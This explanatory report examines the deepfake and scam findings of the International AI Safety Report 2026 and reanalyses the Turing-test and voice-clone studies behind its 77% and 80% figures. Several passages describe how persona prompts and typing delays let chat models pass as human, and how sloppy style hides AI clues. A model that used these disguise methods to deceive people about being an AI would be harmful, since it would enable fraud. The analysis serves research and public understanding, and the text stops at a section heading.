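# Deepfakes, scams and synthetic content in the International AI Safety Report 2026: the findings and the evidence behind them

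## What does the Report say about synthetic content and crime?

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). Criminals and abusers use it to defraud, blackmail and humiliate people, often with deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ("the Report") is an international review of research on advanced AI, and its five-page section 2.1.1 covers these crimes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed other people's research for the section and found ample evidence that the harm occurs, but very little evidence of how often it does.

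### Origin, process and scope

In November 2023 the UK hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific review of the most advanced AI. The UK government set the terms in a statement of 2 November, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair the review. The writers would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

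The Report's first edition appeared in January 2025, and two shorter updates followed that year. The second update, from 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) is a copy of it. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), lists the rise in deepfake incidents among its half-dozen highlights.

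Over 100 experts contributed to the Report. A team of more than 30 wrote the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, civil society groups, companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations (UN), the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one panel member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States attended the Bletchley summit but is not among the 29. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content, so a government's nomination of a panel member does not mean that it endorses any particular figure in the Report.

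The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images, audio or computer code. The 2026 edition narrows the scope to "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, environmental effects, privacy or copyright, which were in the 2025 edition.

Synthetic content only partly fits that narrower scope. Image quality does depend on the newest models. The Report shows four images that leading generators made from the same prompt, a person explaining cell division in a university meeting room, and they become far more realistic between March 2022 and November 2025. But much of the abuse described in section 2.1.1 requires only cheap, widely available tools, and some of the research behind it is several years old. The Report considers only evidence published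 before December 2025.

### How a model copies a voice or a face

General-purpose AI learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers pass very large numbers of images, recordings or texts through a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Bengio and colleagues describe how the first layers of an image model may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns such as faces. Once trained, a model can produce new material in the style of its training data.

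A voice clone is synthetic speech made from a recording of a particular person to sound like that person. A speech model trained on many speakers learns how words sound in general and how pitch, timbre and accent vary between speakers. In a common design, the software converts a recording of the target into numbers that describe the voice, and the model uses those numbers to turn any typed sentence into speech that sounds like the target. Because the model has already learned most of what it needs to produce speech, the recording can be short, and the target need never have said the words in the typed sentence.

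Developers train many image generators by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise alone and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. Altering an existing photograph works in much the same way, except that the software keeps one part of the picture, such as the face, and the model generates the rest to match. A nudify app sells this kind of alteration as a service. A user uploads an ordinary photo of someone and receives a fake nude or sexual image that combines the person's real face with a generated body.

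A developer's control over these tools depends on where they run. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and change it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot recall it after release.

### Four harms to individuals

Bengio and colleagues sort the harms to individuals into four kinds.

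- **Defamation.** Someone makes and releases fake content that shows a person in a compromising activity, such as sex or drug use. The aim is to damage the person's reputation or career, or to drive them out of politics, journalism or entertainment.
- **Psychological abuse and bullying.** The main purpose is to cause the target distress. The victims are often children.
- **Scams and fraud.** A criminal might, for example, imitate a victim's voice in an audio clip in order to authorise a payment.
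- **Blackmail and extortion.** The offender makes fake content, such as intimate images, and threatens to release it unless the target pays. Sextortion is blackmail of this kind with sexual images, real or fake.

The section's main text adds a few more harms. Blackmailers may demand secrets or real nude images instead of money. Identity thieves may imitate a voice to persuade a system administrator to hand over login details. Deepfakes may also make recordings less reliable as evidence in court, a concern the Report attributes to other researchers and does not discuss further.

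The four kinds differ in the offender's purpose. The same fake nude image can be used to defame, torment or extort someone, and an outsider who finds it online often cannot tell which. Anyone who counts cases by kind therefore has to know or guess the motive.

This is also why sexual content has no row of its own in the Report's list of harms, although it takes up more of section 2.1.1 than any other kind of content. The Report discusses it under two headings. Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of minors, whether a camera or a model produced it. The Report's main claim about intimate imagery is that it overwhelmingly targets women and girls, and that abusive partners use it too. On child sexual abuse material, the Report cites a 2023 study that found hundreds of such images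 in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. It adds that schools have reported pupils making fake nudes of classmates.

### Cheap tools and missing data

The Report says that accessible tools have "substantially lowered the barrier" to making harmful synthetic content at scale. Many of these tools are free or cheap, need no technical skill and allow anonymous use.

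The evidence for this claim concerns how easily an abuser can find a tool. The Report cites research on the market for nudify apps and on image generators that lack safeguards. It does not attribute a given amount of additional crime to easier access. Elsewhere it defines "marginal risk" as the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, but it gives no estimate of this for synthetic content. It says the shortage of data makes it difficult to assess how much AI increases risk overall. A fraudster could imitate a relative on the telephone long before voice cloning existed, and photo-editing software could produce fake nudes, so a measure of AI's contribution would have to subtract such cases.

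The Report's second claim is that systematic data on how often the harm occurs and how severe it is are lacking. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, whose editors collect reported cases of AI-related harm, mostly from news articles. The Report names two, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and uses the second to show that reported cases have risen since 2021. Victims and institutions often don't report fraud and abuse because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. The Report finds little expert agreement, particularly on how common AI-enabled extortion is, how much synthetic child sexual abuse material circulates in schools, and how often people use fakes for sabotage (deliberately damaging someone's reputation).

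The Report's introduction lists harms from AI-generated media among the risks that "now have robust empirical evidence". Studies and case reports establish that people commit these crimes with AI and that the victims suffer. But hardly anyone has measured how many victims there are, which is why the introduction can seem to conflict with section 2.1.1.

### The figures and the studies behind them

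The seven figures that recur in summaries of the section or support its main points come from seven works, which differ a good deal in age and method.

Two of the figures concern whether people can tell synthetic content from real. The 77% figure comes from *People Cannot Distinguish GPT-4 from a Human in a Turing Test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), in which participants held five-minute text conversations and then judged whether the other party was human. A model's pass rate is the share of conversations in which participants judged it to be human. The 80% figure comes from *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). Bengio and colleagues present both figures as signs that synthetic content became harder to recognise after January 2025. They add that content combining video, audio and text seems easier to spot than text or audio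 alone.

Three more figures describe how widespread sexual deepfakes are. The oldest, 96%, comes from *The State of Deepfakes* by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), which the company Deeptrace published. The opening summary of section 2.1.1 gives it in the present tense as the share of online deepfake videos that are pornographic, although the study is more than two years older than the earliest of the image generators whose pictures the Report compares. The 15% comes from *Behind the Deepfake*, a British survey by Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024). The 2.2% comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024).

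The 96% and 15% figures come from separate works five years apart, although the Report gives both in one sentence that begins "One study estimated". The same sentence includes the claim that the "vast majority" of nudify apps explicitly target women, which comes from a third source, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. The Office of the Chair gave a more exact figure for this result, 19 of 20 popular apps.

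The last two figures concern countermeasures. *Do Content Warnings Help People Spot a Deepfake?* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2022) tested warning labels on videos. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) used deepfakes that circulated online in 2024 to test detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI made a piece of content.

| Figure | What it measures, as the Report gives it | Study | Year |
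|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | How often participants took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's after a five-minute conversation | Jones and colleagues | 2025 |
| 80% | How often listeners took a voice clone for the real speaker | Barrington and colleagues | 2025 |
| 96% | Share of deepfake videos that are pornographic | Ajder and colleagues | 2019 |
| 15% | Share of UK adults who report having seen deepfake pornographic images | Sippy and colleagues | 2024 |
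| 2.2% | Share of respondents in ten countries who said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them | Umbach and colleagues | 2024 |
| 10.7% to 21.6% | Participants' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos, without and with warning labels | Lewis and colleagues | 2022 |
| About 50% | How much worse detectors perform on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets | Chandra and colleagues | 2025 |

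The seven percentages cannot be combined into an overall measure of danger because they have different bases: conversations, judgements of voices, videos, adults in one country, and survey respondents in ten countries. Only the 2.2% figure measures how many people say they were targets, and none measures the number of frauds or the money lost.

### Countermeasures

The Report says that labels and detectors show "mixed effectiveness", mainly because of the findings in the last two rows of the table. It is more positive about methods that record where content came from. A watermark is a machine-readable signal that a generator places in content as it creates it, so that software can check the origin later. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. Cameras can attach such a record too, which helps to prove that a photograph is real. Developers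 could also keep logs of everything their models produce and compare suspect content with those logs, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

Skilled users can remove watermarks, especially when they run an open-weight model themselves. The Report therefore describes using several methods together as more promising than relying on any single one. Developers can also try to prevent harmful images from being generated by limiting access to vetted users, blocking harmful requests, or filtering sexual content out of training data. The Report describes this filtering as an emerging and effective way to make non-consensual intimate imagery harder to create.

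### The boundary with political influence

Section 2.1.1 leaves out manipulation, which the Report defines as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding. The next section, 2.1.2, covers political propaganda, persuasion by chatbots and emotional dependence on AI companions. Its evidence is different, mostly experiments in which researchers measure people's opinions before and after they read AI-written text or talk to a chatbot.

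The Report's material on AI-assisted fraud is split between the two sections, since a scam works by persuading someone. Section 2.1.2 also mentions criminals who use AI-generated messages to talk people out of money or sensitive information. One of its illustrations is a phishing email (a deceptive message meant to make the recipient give something away) that an AI model wrote from a profile of its target.

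### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem policymakers face when they must decide about a new technology before there is strong evidence on its risks and benefits. AI systems change quickly, while studies of their effects take time and are hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues offer no rule for choosing between acting early and waiting, but respond to the dilemma by setting out what researchers know as concretely as possible and marking the gaps.

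The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body, has since described the same problem. Its *Preliminary Report*, which the UN published on 1 July 2026, warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. The agreement between the two reports is weaker corroboration than it might be, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*.

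Synthetic content is already causing harm, whereas for many other risks in the Report, such as loss of control over AI systems, the dilemma is whether to act against something that may never happen. But governments lack the information to choose among remedies for synthetic content. Without reliable counts, they cannot easily tell whether voice-clone fraud or fake nudes in schools does more damage, or whether a new law has reduced either. The choice matters because the remedies address different harms. Better detectors might help a bank stop an impostor's phone call, but they would do little for a child whose classmates are sharing a fake nude that everyone already knows is fake.

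## What does the 77% figure measure?

The 77% figure comes from a Turing test, in which people held five-minute text conversations and tried to work out whether their unseen partner was a person or a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to judge machine intelligence. Researchers now also use it to find out whether people notice when they are talking to AI, which is the question that matters for fraud.

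In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments. The 77% is GPT-4o's pass rate in the second experiment, in which real people scored 71%. The Report omits the 71%, and the 77% is easy to misread without it.

### The first experiment

Jones and Bergen (2024) describe the first experiment in a separate preprint with the same title. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person played one round. A fifth of them acted as "witnesses", who had to convince their partner that they were human. The rest were interrogators. The researchers randomly assigned each interrogator to a human witness or to one of three programs: GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, or ELIZA.

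Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, because people sometimes credit even simple programs with human qualities. If interrogators had mistaken ELIZA for a person half the time, a high score for GPT-4 would have meant little.

The conversations took place in a window that looked like an ordinary messaging app. The interrogator wrote first, the two sides took turns, and no message could exceed 300 characters. Afterwards the interrogator judged whether the other side was a human or an AI, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and actual humans in 67%.

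Jones and Bergen decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if its pass rate did not differ significantly from 50% and ELIZA's fell clearly below 50%. Both conditions held. But with only about 100 games for each kind of witness, the estimate of GPT-4's pass rate was imprecise, with a plausible range of 44% to 63%. The interrogators do not seem to have been just guessing, since those who judged GPT-4 to be human reported an average confidence of 73%.

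### The persona and the delays

Jones and Bergen gave both GPT models a prompt (written instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts), so they did not test GPT-4 in the form that ChatGPT users meet. The prompt described a young, rather sassy person who types fast and mostly in lower case, spells badly, swears occasionally and never writes a full sentence where a word or two will do. This person is poor at maths, doesn't know much and isn't trying very hard to prove anything. The researchers also supplied a name, an American city, the local time, recent news and the current pop charts, so that the models could answer questions about events after their training data ended.

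They chose this persona because an earlier version of it had the highest pass rate in their previous test, which was run on a public website and reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). With that version, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games, compared with 6% for the least successful prompt.

The researchers also delayed the language model's replies so that near-instant answers would not give it away. Each delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character in the reply (for typing), about 0.03 seconds per character in the message it answered (for reading), and a random pause for thought. A 30-character reply to a 50-character question would take 1 + 9 + 1.5 = 11.5 seconds before the random pause. The prompt asked for most messages to be shorter than 30 characters. Even an interrogator who typed instantly would have received no more than about two dozen 30-character replies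 in five minutes.

### What the interrogators asked

Most interrogators spent their five minutes on ordinary conversation rather than probing for weaknesses. In 36% of games they made small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and in 25% they asked about opinions, experiences or humour. Only 13% tested knowledge or reasoning.

Interrogators who used less common approaches were right more often. Those who asked about logic or maths reached the correct verdict 78% of the time, and those who asked about human experiences 75%. Those who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but an interrogator who makes that accusation has often already noticed something. Jones and Bergen warn that these are correlations. Interrogators were not randomly assigned questions to ask, so it is not clear that the questions led to the better verdicts. The figures also cover all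 four kinds of witness, including ELIZA, which most people identified correctly anyway.

Of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, 43% concerned linguistic style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators took informality and spelling mistakes as signs of a human, and the persona used both. But some interrogators identified an AI witness because it seemed to be forcing a character or was too informal, and some judged real people to be AIs for the same reasons.

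### The replication that produced the 77%

*Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, describes the second experiment in more detail. The participants were 111 undergraduates who received course credit. Unlike the Prolific participants, they played several rounds each and switched between the roles of interrogator and witness. They completed 616 games, 395 with AI witnesses and 221 with human ones, so the average student acted as interrogator between five and six times.

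The AI witnesses were ELIZA and nine versions of GPT-4o, each with a different prompt. The researchers used ELIZA and three of the prompts, including the casual young persona, more often than the rest. The 77% figure is for GPT-4o with that persona alone. Across all the AI witnesses, the students recognised the machine in 60% of games and took it for a human in 40%.

The 77% also comes from a modest number of games. No student met the same AI witness twice, so the persona played at most 111 games, and the way the researchers divided the 395 AI games suggests fewer than 100. A sample of that size has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points in each direction, so the six-point gap between GPT-4o and the human witnesses could easily be due to chance. The data support the claim that GPT-4o did about as well as a real student, but there were too few games to show that it did better.

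### From pass rates to accuracy

A pass rate covers only the conversations with AI witnesses. Measuring how well interrogators could tell people from machines also requires their verdicts on humans. If half of all witnesses are human, the interrogators' accuracy is the average of the share of humans they correctly called human and the share of AI witnesses they correctly called AI.

In the replication, interrogators were right about 71% of the humans and 23% of the GPT-4o witnesses, so their accuracy was (0.71 + 0.23) / 2 = 47%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, their accuracy with GPT-4 was (0.67 + 0.46) / 2 = 56.5%.

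| Participants | AI witness | Judged human: AI | Judged human: real people | Accuracy if half the witnesses are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 72.5% |
| Prolific | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 58.5% |
| Prolific | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 56.5% |
| Undergraduates | GPT-4o with persona | 77% | 71% | 47% |

The students tended to answer "human" whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An interrogator who always answered "human" would produce a pass rate of 100% and still have an accuracy of 50%. A reader who sees the 77% without the 71% may well conclude, wrongly, that people misjudge AI text three times out of four, which would be far worse than guessing.

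The 77% figure alone doesn't show whether the students could tell GPT-4o from a person. If they had also recognised 99% of the humans, their accuracy would have been 61%, and it would be fair to say that they noticed a difference. They actually recognised 71% of the humans, which shows that they noticed none.

By the same calculation, interrogators in the first experiment had a slight ability to tell GPT-4 from real people. Jones and Bergen treat GPT-4's pass rate of 54% as equivalent to guessing, but interrogators called real people human more often than they called GPT-4 human, and the difference was statistically significant. The title of the paper therefore fits the replication better than the experiment with GPT-4.

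Rathi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 64% for the students. This is higher than the 47% because it includes the games with ELIZA and with GPT-4o's less successful prompts, and people can often recognise an AI system that imitates a human badly. The 47% is the students' accuracy against the researchers' most successful prompt.

The two experiments also cannot show that AI-generated content has become harder to recognise, which is the claim Bengio and colleagues cite the 77% to support. The experiment that produced the 77% used both a different model and different participants from the one that produced the 54%, and students may differ from Prolific workers in how readily they take a stranger for a human.

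### How the wording changed

The main text of the Report stays close to the source. It names GPT-4o, mentions the conversation and gives the figure as "77% of the time". The summary at the head of the section omits the conversation and the model's name, and refers only to AI-generated text. Someone who reads only the summary could think the figure covers essays or news articles, which the experiment did not include. Neither passage mentions the persona. Cameron Jones, the study's first author, belongs to the Report's writing group, so the writers could have obtained the missing details.

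Newspapers changed the claim further. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) refers to a study in which "77% of participants misidentified text generated by ChatGPT", and the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* has the same sentence. Both count people instead of conversations, which makes little difference here. Each student talked with the persona at most once, so 77% of the conversations with it were also 77% of the students who talked with it.

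The phrase "text generated by ChatGPT" departs further from the study. ChatGPT normally writes tidy paragraphs and readily states that it is an AI, but the students encountered a model that researchers had set up to write like a careless young person and conceal that it was an AI.

The business newsletter EnterpriseAM went further and wrote that 77% of participants were "unable to distinguish" AI text from human text. A single verdict, right or wrong, does not show whether a person can tell the two apart. With only two possible answers, many of the 23% of students who were right about GPT-4o would have been right by luck.

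### A stricter test with two partners

In Turing's own three-party version of the test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the human. A general tendency to answer "human" can't affect the result, because the interrogator must give that answer for exactly one of the two. The interrogators' accuracy therefore follows directly from the machine's score. If they pick the machine as the human 73% of the time, they are right 27% of the time.

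Jones and Bergen ran this version next. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and UC San Diego described the results in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students and some recruited through Prolific. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given a persona prompt, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person in the other half of the screen. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, 56% of the time, which was not statistically different from chance. The researchers repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, and the models still passed.

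When the models had no persona, interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time and LLaMa 38%. They mistook GPT-4o, the model behind the Report's figure, for the human 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA (23%). So when interrogators could compare GPT-4o without a persona side by side with a person, they were right almost four times out of five.

The 73% is better evidence than the 77% that people can fail to recognise AI in conversation, because it needs no correction for interrogators' bias towards one answer. But the low scores without a persona prompt mean that the danger depends on someone choosing to disguise the model. This is little reassurance for section 2.1.1, since a fraudster has every reason to write such a prompt, and Jones thinks doing so is relatively easy.

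Interrogators in all these experiments also knew that their partner might be a machine, and their only task was to find out. Jones and Bergen think their results therefore understate how often AI would deceive people in ordinary life, where few are on their guard. On the other hand, many frauds are harder to carry out than a five-minute casual chat with a stranger. The model did not need information about the interrogator's family or bank, and it did not have to request money, which might itself raise suspicion.

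### People who only read the conversation

Many people who come across AI text online read it without talking to the AI themselves, such as when they see its posts in a public forum or someone shows them an exchange and asks what they think. To test this situation, Rathi and colleagues gave 50 transcripts from the replication to each of 50 more students from the same population.

These readers judged GPT-4o with the casual persona to be human 84% of the time and real humans to be human 73% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Their accuracy in telling the two apart was therefore (0.73 + 0.16) / 2 = 44.5%. They correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so inattention does not explain the result.

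The prompt affected readers' judgments too. GPT-4o passed 64% of the time when prompted to adopt a sarcastic, moody persona. With a minimal prompt, which told it only that it was in a Turing test and should persuade the interrogator that it was human, it passed 30% of the time.

Across all witnesses, the readers were 60% accurate and the students who had held the conversations (the interrogators) were 64% accurate, a difference that was not significant. The interrogators had the advantage of being able to follow up suspicious answers and see how long each reply took, but Rathi and colleagues suggest they may not have known which questions would expose a machine. An earlier study by the same group found that interrogators were more accurate by about 16 percentage points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations. If the newer result is right, a friend who reads a suspicious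 chat afterwards is not much more likely to spot an AI than the person who had the chat.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a three-party test they ran in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. They predicted that the model would fail, because Finnish makes up a small share of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the formal written language. Each judge's questions went to both another participant and the model, and the judge saw the two answers side by side. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

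Of the 36 judges, 17 (47%) correctly identified the human at the end, 16 (44%) chose the model, and 3 were undecided. That is no better than chance, so ChatGPT 5.2 passed. But the sample is small, and given the margin of error, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly one-third to two-thirds.

The model wrote its own persona. The researchers gave it the participants' description of the experiment and asked it to compose a suitable prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Bergen had remarked that the models in the three-party test could appear human but seemed less able to work out what that would take. The Finnish result suggests that this gap has narrowed. If so, a fraudster would not need to refine a persona over hundreds of conversations.

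Judges in Finland did worst when they relied on language. Many took colloquial words and small slips as signs of a human, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. Those who looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, did somewhat better. So did those who tested for known weaknesses of language models, though there were few such attempts. The American interrogators had also looked mainly at style, which was what the model imitated most easily in both countries.

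*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same task. People and both models wrote answers to questions about short stories that involve deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 human interrogators each saw pairs of answers, one human and one AI, and had to pick out either the human's or the AI's.

Zhao and colleagues measured success with a sensitivity score that is zero for guesswork and rises as people get better at telling human and AI answers apart. When people had to find the human's answer, the score fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. When they had to find the AI's answer, it fell from 1.36 to 0.77. All four scores are above chance. This is firmer support than the 77% figure for the Report's claim that AI text has become harder to recognise, because the task stayed the same while the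 model changed.

The answers still differed in ways that people failed to notice. A simple statistical model based on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 92%. GPT-4's answers were identifiable mainly because they were too long. GPT-5's were closer to human length, and the remaining clues were mostly punctuation and the absence of typing errors. A persona that leaves out full stops and misspells words would hide those clues.

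AI seems less able to pass as human in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test of spoken dialogue, human judges could tell humans from machines about 73% of the time.

### Articles and experienced readers

Results for longer writing look very different. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles in English and label each as human or AI-written. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. The most accurate readers were people who often used language models for their own writing. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only 1 of the 300 articles.

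These readers had no special training and received no feedback. Their vote did better than most of the detection software in the comparison, and it stayed accurate even when the AI text had been paraphrased or "humanised" (rewritten to remove typical features of AI writing). The readers relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, but they also noticed more complex qualities of the writing.

The one mistake in 300 was made by a majority vote, which removes many individual errors, so a single experienced reader could make mistakes more often. If five readers judged independently and each was right 93% of the time, their majority would be wrong about once in 300 articles. Real readers tend to misjudge the same texts, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but 93% would still be far above any accuracy that interrogators achieved against a disguised model in the chat experiments.

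Both GPT-4o results can be true because the tasks are so different. An article has hundreds of words of continuous prose, in which a model's habits of phrasing and structure can show. In the chat experiments, participants saw short, casual messages under a time limit, and the persona's instructions suppressed most of the model's usual style. It is therefore hard to predict from the 77% whether an editor would recognise an AI-written article, or from Russell and colleagues' result whether someone would recognise an AI on a dating app.

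### Whether knowing AI helps

In its section on manipulation, the Report states that people who know about AI or use it often are just as likely as others to be deceived by it, citing the three-party Turing test. Other chat experiments had similar results. In the first Prolific experiment, interrogators who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about language models and those who used chatbots more often did no better. Age was the only personal characteristic that made a significant difference, and older interrogators were less accurate. Among the students who read transcripts, neither knowledge of language models nor experience with them predicted accuracy.

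Russell and colleagues' finding conflicts with the Report's sentence as written, because their frequent users were harder to deceive. This is partly because the studies measured experience differently. The Turing tests used people's own ratings of their knowledge and how often they used chatbots for any purpose. Most of the Prolific interrogators already used chatbots at least once a month, so there were few complete novices to compare them with. Russell and colleagues' experts used models specifically for writing, so they had already seen a lot of the kind of AI prose they had to judge.

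Zhao and colleagues' results fall in between. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others when the AI's answers came from GPT-4. When the answers came from GPT-5, frequent users were better at picking out the AI's answer but not at picking out the human's. Perhaps they learn what a current model's writing looks like, and this helps them only when they are looking for it.

Jones and Bergen's early public Turing test also provides contrary evidence. People who knew more about language models were more accurate, and so were people who had played more games. Jones and Bergen suggested that learning and practice might protect people from deception, but the link with practice may also exist because players who were good at the game kept playing. The transcript readers did not improve over the 50 conversations they each judged, but they did not learn which of their answers were right until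 the end.

The Report's statement is therefore sound for brief chats with a model posing as a human, except in the early public test, but too broad for AI-written text in general. It also does not settle whether teaching people to recognise AI would help, because none of these studies trained a randomly chosen group and compared it with an untrained one, and self-rated knowledge is a weak substitute for such training. The most common advice, to look for odd or overly perfect language, may do harm in a chat, where both the American and the Finnish participants took sloppy writing as proof of a human.

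## Can people recognise synthetic voices, images and video?

People who know that some of the material in front of them is fake usually do slightly better than guessing. In most experiments, they correctly label between 50% and 65% of voices, pictures and videos as real or AI-generated, compared with 50% by chance. The Report's 80% figure for voice clones comes from an experiment in which listeners judged who was speaking, not whether the voice was artificial, so it doesn't show that people are much worse at detecting cloned voices.

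### Two experiments with voice clones

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, started with recordings of 220 native English speakers in the United States. They cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make a fake phone call from President Biden in January 2024. They gave the software a speaker's answers to only two of 32 prompts, and it then produced artificial versions of the speaker's recordings with the same words. The clips that listeners heard averaged about five seconds.

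In the first experiment, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices might be AI-generated. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of the pairs of real recordings of one speaker, and for 83% of the pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of that speaker. Barrington and colleagues summarise the result for clones as approximately 80%, which is the figure the Report uses.

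When listeners heard real recordings of two people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same person" for only 11% of pairs, so listeners were not simply giving that answer every time. The clones were less convincing than real recordings. Only 27% of listeners accepted every pair that included a clone, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine pair.

In the second experiment, a separate group of 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They heard two examples of each kind beforehand, and half of the test clips were clones. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, an average of 64%. This is clearly better than guessing, although a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

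### How the Report words the result

Bengio and colleagues describe the finding in two ways. In the main text, they write that people took clones "to be the real speaker" in 80% of cases, which fits the first experiment. In the summary at the head of the section, they write that listeners "mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers" 80% of the time. Many readers will take this to mean that listeners thought they were hearing a human instead of a machine, but that happened 39% of the time in the second experiment.

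The 80% indicates how closely the clones resembled particular people, which matters when a fraudster impersonates a relative or an executive. Even in the main text's wording, it is not quite an error rate. A good clone should sound like the person it copies, so "same person" is a fair answer, and a listener who gave it might still have suspected AI if asked. The clones' success in passing as human speech is a separate measure, and that figure was 39%.

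The Report also cites *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), together with a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies), to support its statement that people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. In the paper's second experiment, however, listeners on average did better than chance on both real and cloned voices. The Report lists the finding among developments since January 2025, although the preprint came out in October 2024.

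In the preprint, the researchers disclose that Hany Farid co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops techniques for detecting AI-generated content, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people need technical help. However, the recordings and anonymised responses are public, so anyone can check the figures. Barrington and colleagues cite three earlier studies by other groups, in which listeners were 70% to 80% accurate with less advanced synthetic voices.

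### Clues in a voice

Listeners in the second experiment did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues followed this up by testing 30 new listeners, whose median accuracy was 57% for clips of someone reading a text, 77% for unscripted answers, and 83% for clips in which a speaker read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the effects of length and spontaneity.

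They suggest that someone who receives a suspicious call should keep the caller talking, for example by asking open-ended questions. This advice is plausible, but nobody in the experiments held a conversation with a clone. In the first experiment, longer clips made listeners more likely to answer "same person", so a long call might strengthen the impression that the caller is a relative while also giving more chances to notice something artificial.

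Many listeners said they paid attention to inflection, breathing and background noise. The researchers found that background noise had no significant effect on accuracy, and since real phone calls are often noisy, they recommend ignoring it. The most accurate listeners relied on the pace of speech more often than the least accurate did.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners tended to label voice clones as human. Hyperrealism occurs when people judge AI-generated material to be real more often than they do genuine material. The clones as a group were not hyperrealistic, but a few sounded more human than the person they copied.

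### The average of 56 papers

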